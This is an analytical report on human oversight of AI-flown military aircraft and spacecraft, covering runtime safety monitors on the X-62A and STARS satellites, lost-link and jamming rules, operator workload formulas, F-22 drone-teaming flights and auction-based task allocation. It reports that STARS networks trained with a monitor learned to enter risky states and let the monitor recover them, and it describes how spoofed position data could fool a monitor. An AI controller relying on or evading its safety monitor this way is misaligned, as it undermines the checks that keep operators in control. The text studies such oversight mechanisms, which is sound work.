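A monitor that can overrule a human pilot can also overrule a neural network. Still, the US military had long kept machine learning out of aircraft controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* attributes this to the high risk and the lack of independent control. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme addressed the problem with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI agents flew it, while safety pilots on board could disconnect them by separate means.

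The first flights took place in December 2022. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that agents from four companies flew within a 17-hour period. The team varied the starting conditions and used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, but the agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation. This difference matters for any monitor that relies on a simulated recovery, because its guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

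Engineers then changed the agents between flights, often overnight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of software changes. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip" system for the pace of the software updates, because the team could fly an updated agent within hours without raising new safety issues. The tests also had "knock-it-off" criteria for stopping an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, one of the developers.

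The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, a record without failures would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure on about 13% of flights, and the software kept changing. The published accounts also don't state how close the agents came to the limits. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials declined to release the win-loss ratio, citing national security. An altitude floor of 10,000 feet also leaves far more room for recovery than an aircraft has when it hides behind ridges.

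Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a late-2025 test of the X-62A in which the pilots received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the AI flew an evasive manoeuvre with no input from them. The account comes from Lockheed Martin, which helped run the test, and doesn't include the number of attempts or the success rate. A crew might want an assistant to do this, but evasion is harder to time than a pull-up. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because the ground doesn't move, whereas a missile changes course. A false warning would also make the aircraft manoeuvre sharply for no reason.

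### Satellites with adjustable limits

In the X-62A dogfights, a person in the cockpit was the final safeguard. A satellite has no one aboard, so its software has to do more of the checking. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons et al., 2025) describes STARS, a three-year US Air Force project on satellites that fly around another spacecraft to inspect it. Neural networks trained by trial and reward choose the thrust, and an operator on the ground supervises.

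The monitor in STARS enforces up to 14 constraints at once. The inspecting satellite must keep its distance, slow down as it approaches, keep its sensors off the Sun, maintain its battery charge, and stay on paths where it would drift clear if its thrusters failed. Switching to a backup manoeuvre whenever one of these was at risk would keep interrupting the inspection. For most constraints the monitor therefore looks for the permitted command closest to the one that the network proposed:

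minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to every constraint

If the network commands a burst of thrust that would bring the satellite slightly too close, the monitor reduces the burst and the inspection continues. The limit on total fuel doesn't fit this mathematics, so STARS enforces it with a switch.

Operators set the bounds on a screen, where they can change the value of a constraint, rank constraints by priority or turn one off. They can also override the network with scripted commands. The monitor will enforce a mistyped minimum distance as strictly as a correct one, so whoever is allowed to edit this screen holds much of the authority described in the previous section.

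The team tested the parts separately and then together:

- When networks trained with the monitor running, they came to depend on it. Unless the training penalised each intervention, a network went into risky states and left the monitor to get it out.
- In a laboratory, small drones moved as satellites would. The combined controller and monitor stayed on task and within the constraints despite disturbances.
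- On processors of the kind that spacecraft carry, the networks and most versions of the monitor needed well under 2 milliseconds per decision. That is fast enough for ten decisions a second.
- At the Georgia Institute of Technology, people steered a platform with a joystick, and the monitor kept its simulated sensor out of a forbidden zone whatever they did.

The first result is the most useful for designing an assistant. A network that has learned to rely on its monitor is more dangerous when the monitor is off than a network trained without one, but both may look equally safe in tests with the monitor on. Recording how often the monitor intervenes would show the difference. The team tested none of this in orbit and left studies with operators for later, so it is unknown whether people set the constraints sensibly under pressure.

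Researchers at Stanford and the STARS team also tried to do without a monitor. They proved mathematically that one docking network would always reach its target and never hit it too fast. The proof covered a simplified two-dimensional problem, and the method can't yet handle large networks or complicated motion.

### When the link goes down

A monitor runs on board, so it still works when the data link fails. It can keep an uncrewed aircraft from hitting a hillside, but it doesn't determine what the aircraft should do next. Spacecraft follow a crude rule called "safe mode", in which a satellite responds to a fault by charging its batteries and trying to regain contact with the ground. An uncrewed aircraft near an enemy radar can't wait for contact in the same way.

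When the scout helicopter's pilot drops behind the ridge, the three uncrewed aircraft lose their link. Someone has to decide beforehand what each aircraft will do when that happens, and there are four main options.

| Behaviour | Who holds authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Whoever wrote the rule before take-off | The aircraft is lost to the mission, and its route may cross the radar's coverage or reveal the landing site |
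| Loiter | The aircraft commander, who can't use it until the link returns | Fuel runs down, and a circling aircraft is an easy target |
| Continue the last order | The aircraft commander, who can no longer withdraw the order | The order may no longer make sense |
| Act within a pre-approved area and time | The software, inside bounds that the commander or command post approved | The approver had to foresee the situation |

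A loitering aircraft may be safe from collision but not from attack. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues list loiter circles among the standard end states for a fixed-wing aircraft's recovery because the aircraft can repeat the circle without hitting anything. That calculation does not account for an enemy. Circling for twenty minutes may suit a camera aircraft behind a hill but be fatal to one within range of the radar's missiles.

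Continuing the last order is the best choice for a short gap but gets worse with time. Designers therefore need a threshold at which a silent link counts as lost. If the threshold is two seconds, aircraft will return home whenever a ridge briefly blocks the signal. If it is 30 seconds, an aircraft keeping pace with the helicopter at 220 kilometres an hour will fly another 1.8 kilometres on orders that may be out of date.

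The fourth option gives the software the most freedom and the clearest limits. Suppose the command post has approved ten minutes of searching inside a marked part of the valley. A monitor can enforce both limits because position and time are measurable. It starts the turn before the boundary, as Auto GCAS starts the pull-up before the aircraft reaches the ground. The time limit also caps how outdated the approval can become. In ten minutes, a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers six kilometres, so a valley that was empty when the officer approved the search may be occupied by the end. With the transport helicopters due in twenty minutes, the officer would want any permission to jam or shoot to lapse well before they arrive.

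Limits can also conflict. If the aircraft is about to both hit a slope and leave its approved area, a monitor that deals with the most urgent danger first will turn away from the slope and cross the boundary. This is usually right over friendly territory, but perhaps not beside a neutral country's border. An integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

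In all four cases, someone remains responsible for an aircraft they can't observe. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, discuss the same mismatch in civil aviation, where one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the result. The responsible person then has to monitor the one who acts. A lost link makes this monitoring impossible just when the software has the most freedom, so the commander has to build their judgement into the limits beforehand.

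An assistant also needs a rule for when the link returns. Designers of monitors distinguish unlatched systems, which hand back control as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which wait for a further condition such as a human's confirmation. If the link kept dropping and returning, an unlatched aircraft would keep switching between its orders and its lost-link behaviour. A latched aircraft is steadier, but it keeps circling until a busy commander notices that it is available again. Task allocation determines how the rest of the group covers for it in the meantime.

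### What jamming does to a rule of approval

A link can be lost by accident, for example behind a ridge, but an enemy with a jammer can choose when to block it. Under management by consent, the enemy can use jamming to prevent any action that needs human approval. Under management by exception, where the assistant acts unless a human objects, jamming prevents the human from stopping it.

In the earlier example of the scout group's own jammer, transmitting was worth 2.5 points more than staying silent when the commander was 90% likely to want it on. If nine messages in ten get an answer, insisting on consent loses 0.25 points per decision on average. If the enemy cuts the link, the loss is the full 2.5 points. A missing answer may also be a clue, because the enemy may be jamming to stop an action that would hurt it or to trigger an automatic one that would help it.

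An enemy who learns the lost-link rule can easily exploit it. If every aircraft returns home on losing contact, the enemy can drive them all from a valley with one jammer on a hilltop. If every aircraft becomes free to attack, the enemy can cut the link when civilians are on the road, and the side operating the aircraft will have to answer for any deaths. Giving the aircraft different rules makes them harder to exploit. The camera aircraft could keep searching its approved area, the jamming aircraft could transmit only if the command post had approved that in advance for a fixed period, and the missile aircraft could keep its weapons locked and withdraw. The enemy could still prevent the missile aircraft from firing by jamming its link, because each shot requires human approval.

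### What a monitor cannot check

All the limits so far compare a measurable quantity, such as height, distance, temperature or time, with a number. The rule that an aircraft may attack only lawful targets has no such quantity. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on what that person is doing, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, even if his position hasn't changed. An engineer can program a substitute, such as no weapon release within 500 m of any hospital on a list. The monitor will enforce that rule reliably, but it won't protect a field hospital that opened after the list was made. Holding fire is an obvious backup action, but it doesn't make judging the target any easier. Anyone who claims that runtime assurance keeps a weapon lawful can therefore mean only that it enforces some substitutes for the law, and needs to name them.

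Faulty data is a problem even for purely physical limits, because the monitor often uses the same sensors and maps as the software it checks. If the stored map in the earlier example puts the ground 100 m too low, the system takes over at a calculated height of 525 m, when the jet is really at 425 m. The jet needs 450 m to recover, so it hits the ground even though every component has worked as designed.

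At 150 m/s, the designers could enlarge the margin to allow for a further map error of up to 150 m. Pilots tolerate 1.5 seconds of time available, which is 225 m at that speed, and the existing margin uses 75 m of it. Covering an error of 200 m would require a total margin of 275 m, or about 1.8 seconds, and by the 1995 standard pilots would then start to find the takeovers a nuisance.

Auto GCAS also checks its inputs. It tests hardware and software for single failures, so that a broken navigation unit can't make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Other monitors look for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor more easily than one that gives false but plausible readings. If an enemy feeds an aircraft a false satellite position that drifts by a few metres a second, the values all stay within a reasonable range, and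 the aircraft may leave its approved area while its monitor calculates that it is still inside. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a radar that measures height directly, makes this deception harder.

Detecting the fault isn't enough either. When a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS stops intervening, which is reasonable in a jet whose pilot can look out of the window. An uncrewed aircraft without a link has nobody to take over, so its designers have to decide in advance whether to keep the monitor on, even though it may be wrong, or switch it off.

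## How does one operator direct several uncrewed platforms?

When the data link works, all three uncrewed aircraft may need the scout helicopter's commander at the same time. The number of aircraft one person can handle depends largely on how much each aircraft can do on a single order. An aircraft that needs steering takes up nearly all of one person's attention, while one that can act on the order "search that valley" may need nothing more for a minute or two.

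### From steering to ordering a task

A remote pilot who steers with a stick can't look away for more than a few seconds. With waypoints, the operator marks points on a map, an autopilot flies between them, and the operator comes back when the points no longer suit the situation. But the operator still has to choose the points. If a radar appears beside the route, someone has to notice it, draw a new route and check that the road being watched will still be in the camera's view.

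With a task order, the operator specifies the result and the mission autonomy software chooses the route. It picks one that gives the camera a view of the valley, avoids forbidden areas and leaves enough fuel to return. If the radar appears, the software redraws the route. The plays described earlier are tasks of this kind, prepared and named in advance.

Uhrmann and Schulte, at the Bundeswehr University Munich, built task-based guidance into a helicopter simulator (*Concept, Design and Evaluation of Cognitive Task-Based UAV Guidance*, 2012). The helicopter's commander gave each of three uncrewed aircraft a short list of tasks, such as reconnoitring a route or watching an object. Software on each aircraft added the steps between tasks, such as flying to the start of the route.

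The US Air Force directs the YFQ-44A, one of its first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, from the ground in a similar way. According to the aircraft's maker, Anduril, as reported in Janes, operators from the Air Force's experimental unit upload a mission plan, start the aircraft's autonomous taxi and take-off, and give it tasks while it flies.

Automating the steering frees the operator's attention for other work. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one and then two uncrewed aircraft. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system failures. An autopilot improved their target search as well as their navigation, although it did none of the searching itself.

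However, task orders make an aircraft's actions harder to interpret than direct steering does. An operator who has ordered a search may see the aircraft turn away from the valley and have to work out whether it is avoiding a radar, has lost its satellite position or has finished. The operator gives fewer instructions but spends more of each interaction finding out what has happened.

### What NATO's levels measure

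STANAG 4586, the NATO standard mentioned at the start, grades what a crew can do with an uncrewed aircraft:

1. The crew receives its data indirectly, for example from a ground station that passes on the pictures.
2. The crew receives the data directly from the aircraft.
3. The crew also controls the payload, such as the camera, while someone else flies the aircraft.
4. The crew controls the flight as well, except for launch and recovery.
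5. The crew controls everything, including launch and recovery.

Higher levels are not always better. Level 2 is enough for a pilot who only wants to see behind the next ridge, and it takes little attention. At level 3 one person flies the aircraft and another operates its camera, so the camera operator loses the target if the pilot banks at the wrong moment. At level 4 the crew no longer has to negotiate with a remote pilot, but it takes on that pilot's work. Crews of the US Army's AH-64E Apache can control a Gray Eagle drone at this level.

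The scale measures what a crew can control, not how autonomous the aircraft is. A crew that steers a drone by hand and a crew that orders it to search a valley may both be at level 4, though the first can barely manage one aircraft and the second might manage three. A company that reports "level 4 teaming" therefore hasn't told its customers how much work the crew will have.

### Deriving the fan-out

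Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can direct the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed an early version of the estimate in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. It needs three quantities:

- Neglect time is how long a vehicle can do useful work without attention.
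- Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to give it new orders or answer its question.
- Waiting time is the delay before the interaction really starts, while the operator notices the request and remembers what that vehicle was doing.

Suppose the commander has just finished with the camera aircraft. Until its neglect time runs out, the commander is free to deal with others, and each of those takes one waiting time plus one interaction time. Dividing gives the number of other vehicles that fit into the gap, and adding the camera aircraft gives the total:

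fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 60 seconds of neglect, 15 of interaction and 15 of waiting, the fan-out is 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3, which matches the number of uncrewed aircraft in the scout group. The commander deals with the camera aircraft from 0 to 30 seconds, the jamming aircraft from 30 to 60 and the missile aircraft from 60 to 90. The camera aircraft works alone from second 30 and needs attention again at second 90, when the commander is free.

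Suppose someone tightens the authority limits and each aircraft asks for approval twice as often. Neglect time falls to 30 seconds and the fan-out to 30/30 + 1 = 2. If the commander keeps all three aircraft, each gets 30 seconds of attention, works for 30 seconds and then stands idle for 30, so the three do the useful work of two. An officer who adds an approval step for safety also reduces the number of aircraft the commander can use effectively.

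### What the formula leaves out

The commander in this example can direct at most three aircraft, and only by doing nothing else, because each aircraft takes 30 seconds out of every 90. If the radio and the other crew member also need 30 seconds in every 90, the commander can direct only two. The estimate was made for operators whose whole job is to supervise vehicles, so it is too high for anyone who also has to fly, navigate or fight.

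It also assumes that requests come at even intervals, which they will not against an enemy. When the unexpected radar appears, all three aircraft may need new orders at once, even though the average workload over the mission might look comfortable. At 30 seconds each, the last aircraft gets its orders after 90 seconds, when the helicopter is about 25 seconds from missile range.

A more technical difficulty is that the formula treats waiting time as a fixed number, although part of it is queueing, which increases as vehicles are added. Estimating how many vehicles one operator can direct therefore requires a waiting time that itself depends on the number of vehicles. Simulation avoids this problem by letting the queues form. Neglect time also depends on the situation as well as the vehicle. An aircraft that can search alone for a minute over an empty valley may need help after ten seconds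 over one with a radar in it.

A vehicle may also wait because its operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. It may stop and request instructions, but it may also carry on with a task that no longer makes sense, and then nothing prompts the operator to look. Cummings and Mitchell counted this delay as a kind of waiting, and it was the main kind in their simulation of identical, independent aircraft. Including all the delays cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. With the numbers above, including the 15 seconds of waiting cuts the prediction from 60/15 + 1 = 5 aircraft to three, or by 40%.

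Under management by exception, aircraft don't queue for the operator's approval. Cummings and Mitchell found that loss of awareness alone still lowered the estimate by 36% in this case, because the operator may still need to notice that an aircraft is doing the wrong thing.

### Experiments with one operator and several vehicles

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared the two approval rules, management by consent and management by exception, with each other and with manual control. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft that had to find targets, using a decision aid that was right either always or 95% of the time. They performed clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. The effects on workload depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the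 aid.

The result does not fit the fan-out formula, which predicts that fewer approvals allow more aircraft. Approval requests may keep operators aware of what each aircraft is doing, so they have less to reconstruct when something goes wrong. But a study with twelve people and four aircraft can't establish how far this holds. With enough aircraft, an operator would be unable to read all the requests, let alone judge them.

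In the RoboFlag experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, flexible delegation helped people direct four robots but not eight, which hints at where such a limit lies for one kind of interface. Problems can also arise in a smaller group when no vehicle needs an answer from the operator. In the Munich case described earlier, the commander forgot to have the helicopter's route scouted. The mission plan revealed the gap, but a list of pending questions would not have, because no vehicle was waiting for an answer.

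DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to let small infantry units use far larger swarms, of up to 250 small drones and ground robots, in cities. At the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a single operator from the team led by Raytheon BBN directed 130 physical vehicles and 30 simulated ones, according to the company. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and ordered whole tactics, such as surrounding or searching a building, and the software assigned vehicles to carry them out.

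This is consistent with a fan-out of three because the commander was addressing groups. If one order covers 40 vehicles and each group still needs only 30 seconds of attention, one person can direct three groups, or 120 vehicles. The formula limits how many separate things a person can follow. It puts little limit on the number of machines in each, provided they can work out their own places without operator input.

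Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commander's workload at that exercise in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They estimated it from wearable sensors, using an algorithm that combines five components of workload. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, yet the commander completed the missions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy 100 mixed robots on real missions. That is a fair conclusion from a demonstration, which is much stronger evidence than a simulation. However, the commander belonged to the team that built the system, and no enemy was trying to kill the commander or jam the robots. A commander who is frequently overloaded in an exercise has little spare capacity for worse conditions.

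### The F-22 flights

Fighter pilots, by contrast, have little attention to spare because they fly a combat aircraft alone. The US Air Force has chosen the single-seat F-22 as the first fighter to direct its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, though it is not the easiest choice. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that the F-22 has older communications equipment than the F-35 and must strictly limit its radio emissions, which can give a stealthy aircraft away.

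The first flight was therefore largely a test of the radios. McDonald, in *GA-ASI, Lockheed Martin, and L3Harris team for crewed-uncrewed connectivity flight test*, reports that the companies designed the flight to assess the connections between the crewed jet, the uncrewed jet and a ground station. Over the Nevada Test and Training Range, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that stands in for the newer aircraft. The commands went from the tablet to a computer module in the F-22 that accepts outside software, then by radio to the drone.

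Reports disagree about the date of the flight, but 21 October 2025 is the most reliable because it comes from General Atomics, the company that flew the drone. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) gives that date, as does McDonald and Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* gives 17 October, and AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) refers to a November demonstration. General Atomics announced the flight on 17 November, which probably explains both of the other dates.

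The pilot's order is much less clear. Lockheed Martin (2025) calls it "a specific mission profile", which could mean a task whose details the drone worked out or a route that engineers had loaded before take-off. The MQ-20 flew with General Atomics' own mission autonomy software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the companies released no further details of the mission. There is therefore no public basis for crediting the drone with any particular decision.

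Both companies also had doubts about the tablet. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who had flown in a jet with one and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about a second aircraft. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, thought touch screens might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not necessarily the final design. These remarks are more credible than the companies' praise of the flight because neither man had a commercial reason to make them. In the formula's terms, a tablet lengthens each interaction, which leaves the pilot less time for flying.

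The pilot gave more kinds of orders on the second F-22 flight, in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) reports that the pilot directed the MQ-20 to carry out tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage airborne threats. Some of these orders leave much more to the software than others. The pilot decides where the aircraft goes when setting a waypoint, but on a combat air patrol, in which an aircraft guards an area and intercepts intruders, the software probably chose at least the turns and the speed.

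The company's president, David Alexander, said that the software could use the drone's own sensors to make independent decisions, but he didn't say which decisions. This omission matters most for the threat engagement, where the software might have chosen the target, or only the approach to a target that the pilot had picked. The company has not said whether the pilot had to approve the mock attack. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) also notes the lack of disclosed details.

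The pilot in the February flight used Autonodyne's Bashi pilot-vehicle interface, which may well have still run on a tablet rather than on controls built into the cockpit. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) mentions both a Bashi interface and a tablet in the cockpit for a May test, in which an F-35 pilot sent orders to an MQ-20 over a satellite link. The F-35 stayed on the ground throughout that test, so the test couldn't measure how much work sending orders adds for a pilot who is also flying.

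Crewed fighters flew alongside the Air Force's new uncrewed jets during the summer of 2026, but D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the fighters did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed one of the jets, a YFQ-44A, in a test that the Air Force itself announced. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, and software on the YFQ-44A interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

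Of the three F-22 flights, this is the clearest case of ordering tasks and the first with an aircraft that the Air Force is buying for the purpose. But Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* points out that the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or details of the autonomy software. "Broad instructions" could therefore cover anything from "patrol here" to "defend me". The published accounts of all three flights also lack the figures that the fan-out formula needs, such as how often the pilot had to look at the interface, and for how long.

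### Helicopter teaming in Europe

Helicopters have an advantage over single-seat fighters because one person can fly while another directs the drone. Cowan (2026), in *The future of flight*, reviews manufacturers' work on this. In 2018 Airbus demonstrated that an H145 helicopter could take control of a drone, which the company described at the time as level 5 on the NATO scale. In 2024 the company took part in a full-scale demonstration under MUSHER, a European Union project on helicopter teaming, and in 2025 it flew an H135M with a Flexrotor drone for the Spanish Navy.

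This work led to a kit called HTeaming, which consists of a modem, four antennas, a tablet and software. Airbus planned to offer it later in 2026. At present it lets one crew control one drone. Airbus intends to add control of several, which its spokesman told Cowan requires drones that can carry out part of the mission by themselves and software that condenses what they find. The software is needed because three drones would still send three streams of video for someone to watch, even if they never needed the crew's input.

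Leonardo's trials at Grottaglie in Italy, also part of MUSHER, paired an AW189 helicopter with the SW-4 Solo, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot aboard. People in the AW189's cabin controlled the Solo at various levels of interoperability. Putting the controls in the cabin spares the pilots that work, but it takes up a seat and adds a person who must coordinate with the cockpit. Leonardo's spokesperson conceded that teaming adds workload as well as military strength, because the crew must manage the drone's sensors along with its own.

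### Demonstrated and planned ratios

The table sets these trials beside the plans that companies and officials have built on them.

| Case | Ratio shown so far | Planned ratio | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET swarm | One commander to more than 100 small vehicles, in a field exercise | Up to 250 vehicles | The developers, with government funding |
| Munich helicopter | One commander to three aircraft, in a simulator | None stated | University researchers who built the system |
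| F-22 | One pilot to one aircraft, in flight | Two per fighter, as a planning assumption | Companies for the first two flights, the Air Force for the third |
| Airbus HTeaming | One crew to one drone | Several, with no number given | The manufacturer |

The planning assumption of two uncrewed jets per fighter dates from March 2023, when Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, described a notional fleet of 1,000 for 500 fighters. The Air Force still plans for 1,000 uncrewed jets overall, with 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. Even two may need more attention than a pilot can give. If a pilot needs 60 seconds of every 90 to fly and fight (an invented figure), the remaining 30 are enough to direct one aircraft of the kind in the earlier example. The pilot can direct a second only if each needs half as much attention, or if both can act on the same order.

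None of the flight results in the table comes from an independent evaluator. The Air Force's announcement is official, but the service is also trying to get the programme into production. The ratios of operators to platforms also leave out supporting personnel. The Munich commander had a second pilot to fly the helicopter, the first F-22 test included a ground station, and at Edwards a unit prepares, launches and recovers the YFQ-44A. A force that counted everyone involved might find that it had moved much of the work to other people.

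## How do platforms and command posts share out tasks?

A commander can give fewer orders by giving one to the whole group and letting the aircraft decide who does what. Engineers have three main ways of dividing the tasks. A central planner collects everyone's information and assigns every task. A lead platform does the same for a small group that it belongs to. In a distributed auction, the aircraft bid for tasks and agree on the winners by exchanging messages.

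### Planner, leader or auction

A central planner can compare every combination of aircraft and tasks. Lott and Honary (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* that central planning also concentrates communication, computing and decision authority in one place. An enemy who jams or destroys that site stops the whole group from getting new tasks.

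A lead platform flies near the others, so its links are shorter and harder to cut, but the group still needs a successor if it loses the leader. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation procurement command, describes a test with BQM-177As, uncrewed jets that normally serve as targets. A simulated F/A-18 fighter led the mission and directed the jets to defend patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft moved in, the jets responded according to their tasks. The test showed that the jets could take tasks from a leader, but because the F/A-18 was simulated, it did not show whether a pilot could lead them while flying.

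The survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) distinguishes auctions run by one robot acting as auctioneer from auctions in which the robots work out the winners among themselves. If the group loses its auctioneer, bidding stops, so an auctioneer has the same weakness as a lead platform. The best-known method without an auctioneer is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) published in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*.

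### How the bundle algorithm works

A bundle is the list of tasks that one aircraft currently intends to do. Each aircraft also keeps a table showing, for every task, the highest bid it has received so far and who made it. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Each aircraft calculates how much every available task would add to its bundle, including the effect on its route. Among the tasks for which it can beat the highest bid in its table, it adds the most valuable one. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can't outbid anyone.
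2. Each aircraft sends its table to the aircraft within radio range, which update their own tables and pass the news on.
3. An aircraft that has been outbid on a task drops it, along with every task it added later.
4. The aircraft return to the first step, and stop when the tables no longer change.

The third step drops the later tasks because their values depended on the lost one. Suppose an aircraft plans to scout a bridge and then a nearby crossroads. If another aircraft wins the bridge, the first aircraft will no longer go to the crossroads from the bridge, so its bid for the crossroads is out of date.

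Choi and colleagues prove that the process always ends with no task assigned twice, provided the scoring meets certain conditions. The main one is that a task must never become more valuable because the aircraft already has other tasks. Military tasks often violate this condition. For example, jamming a radar may be worth little on its own but a lot to an aircraft that is also going to attack the site.

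Recent work modifies the algorithm for such cases. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) criticises the original for treating tasks as independent, and has robots bid for groups of nearby tasks instead. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies the algorithm to satellites, whose scores don't meet the condition, so it adjusts the bids to meet it. Waiting for that auction to finish by itself would also leave too little time to schedule the observations.

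### Two aircraft and two tasks

Even when the auction works perfectly, it may not produce the best result. Suppose aircraft A and B can each do one task, and their software scores the tasks as follows.

| | Jamming | Scouting |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 8 | 6 |
| Aircraft B | 7 | 2 |

Both aircraft first bid for jamming, the more valuable task for each. A bids 8 and B bids 7. After they exchange tables, B drops jamming and bids 2 for scouting. A's bundle is full, so nothing changes after that, and the total is 8 + 2 = 10. If A scouted and B jammed, the total would be 6 + 7 = 13.

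A is better than B at both tasks, but only slightly better at jamming and much better at scouting. Moving A from jamming to scouting lowers A's score from 8 to 6, but moving B from scouting to jamming raises B's score by 5, so the swap adds 3 points overall. A's software can't calculate this gain from A's scores alone, and if it uses only those scores, it won't offer the swap because A's score would fall.

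This is a problem for any group of platforms that each follow their own initiative. Each aircraft here takes the most valuable task available to it, and the group still loses 3 points. More accurate software on each aircraft wouldn't help, because the scores are already correct. The aircraft would have to share their scores for tasks they are not taking, or someone would need the authority to give A its second choice. A human commander uses that authority when sending the best pilot on a dull mission that nobody else could manage.

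With two aircraft and one task each, the auction always gets at least half of the best possible total, because it always secures the highest bid, M, and no assignment can score more than 2M. The result can be close to half. If A scored 8 for jamming and 7.9 for scouting, while B scored 7.9 for jamming and 0 for scouting, the auction would yield 8 and the best assignment 15.8. Choi and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound for the full algorithm.

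Lott and Honary's simulations show how large the gap can be in less contrived cases. They tested an asynchronous version of the algorithm, which doesn't require everyone to exchange messages at the same time. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues had adapted this version to real-time use in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (2011). Four simulated robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before moving, and every message arrived. The asynchronous version produced a median total route of 61.5 steps, compared with 50 for the best method, in which each robot keeps generating and recombining plans for the whole team. The best method took about 1.3 seconds of computing, compared with 0.09 for the asynchronous version.

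Another remedy is for every aircraft to run the central planner's calculation itself and carry out only its own part of the plan. If all of them start from the same information, they reach the same plan without bidding. In Lott and Honary's test, a method of this kind took about 5 milliseconds. Its longest individual route was 22.5 steps, compared with 40 for the auction, but its total travel was the longest of the five methods. If two aircraft start from different information, they may produce different plans and each follow its own.

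### When the copies differ

Whatever the method, the platforms need to share four kinds of information:

- Positions, along with fuel, weapons and faults, because these determine what each platform can do.
- Tracks, which are the records of detected objects and where they are going.
- Intentions, meaning which tasks each platform has claimed, started or finished.
- Authority, meaning who may approve each action and until when.

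In *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), a panel at an Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) conference, Space Force official Shannon Pallone said that the links have too little bandwidth to send all the data everywhere. Under jamming, a platform's connection may slow to the speed of a dial-up modem. Platforms and command posts will therefore sometimes hold different copies of the data.

Lost messages most often lead to duplicated work. Lott and Honary ran the ten-target mission with 24 kinds and degrees of message loss. A robot that missed the news that a target was done went there anyway. With the three methods that kept the longest route shortest, this happened 1.35 to 1.71 times per mission on average. Losing half of the messages had a much larger effect on the auction in the test before the robots moved. When every message arrived, the auction produced a complete plan without conflicts in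 all 100 attempts and kept that plan stable in 98. With half of the messages lost, those numbers fell to 35 and 9.

When every robot did the whole calculation, all 100 attempts succeeded at the same rate of message loss, because the experimenters had given the robots identical lists of targets and starting positions and they did not need to exchange messages. Once the robots were moving and depended on one another's reports, this method produced the 1.71 duplicate visits per mission. The simulation also let every collision warning through, which a jammer would not do.

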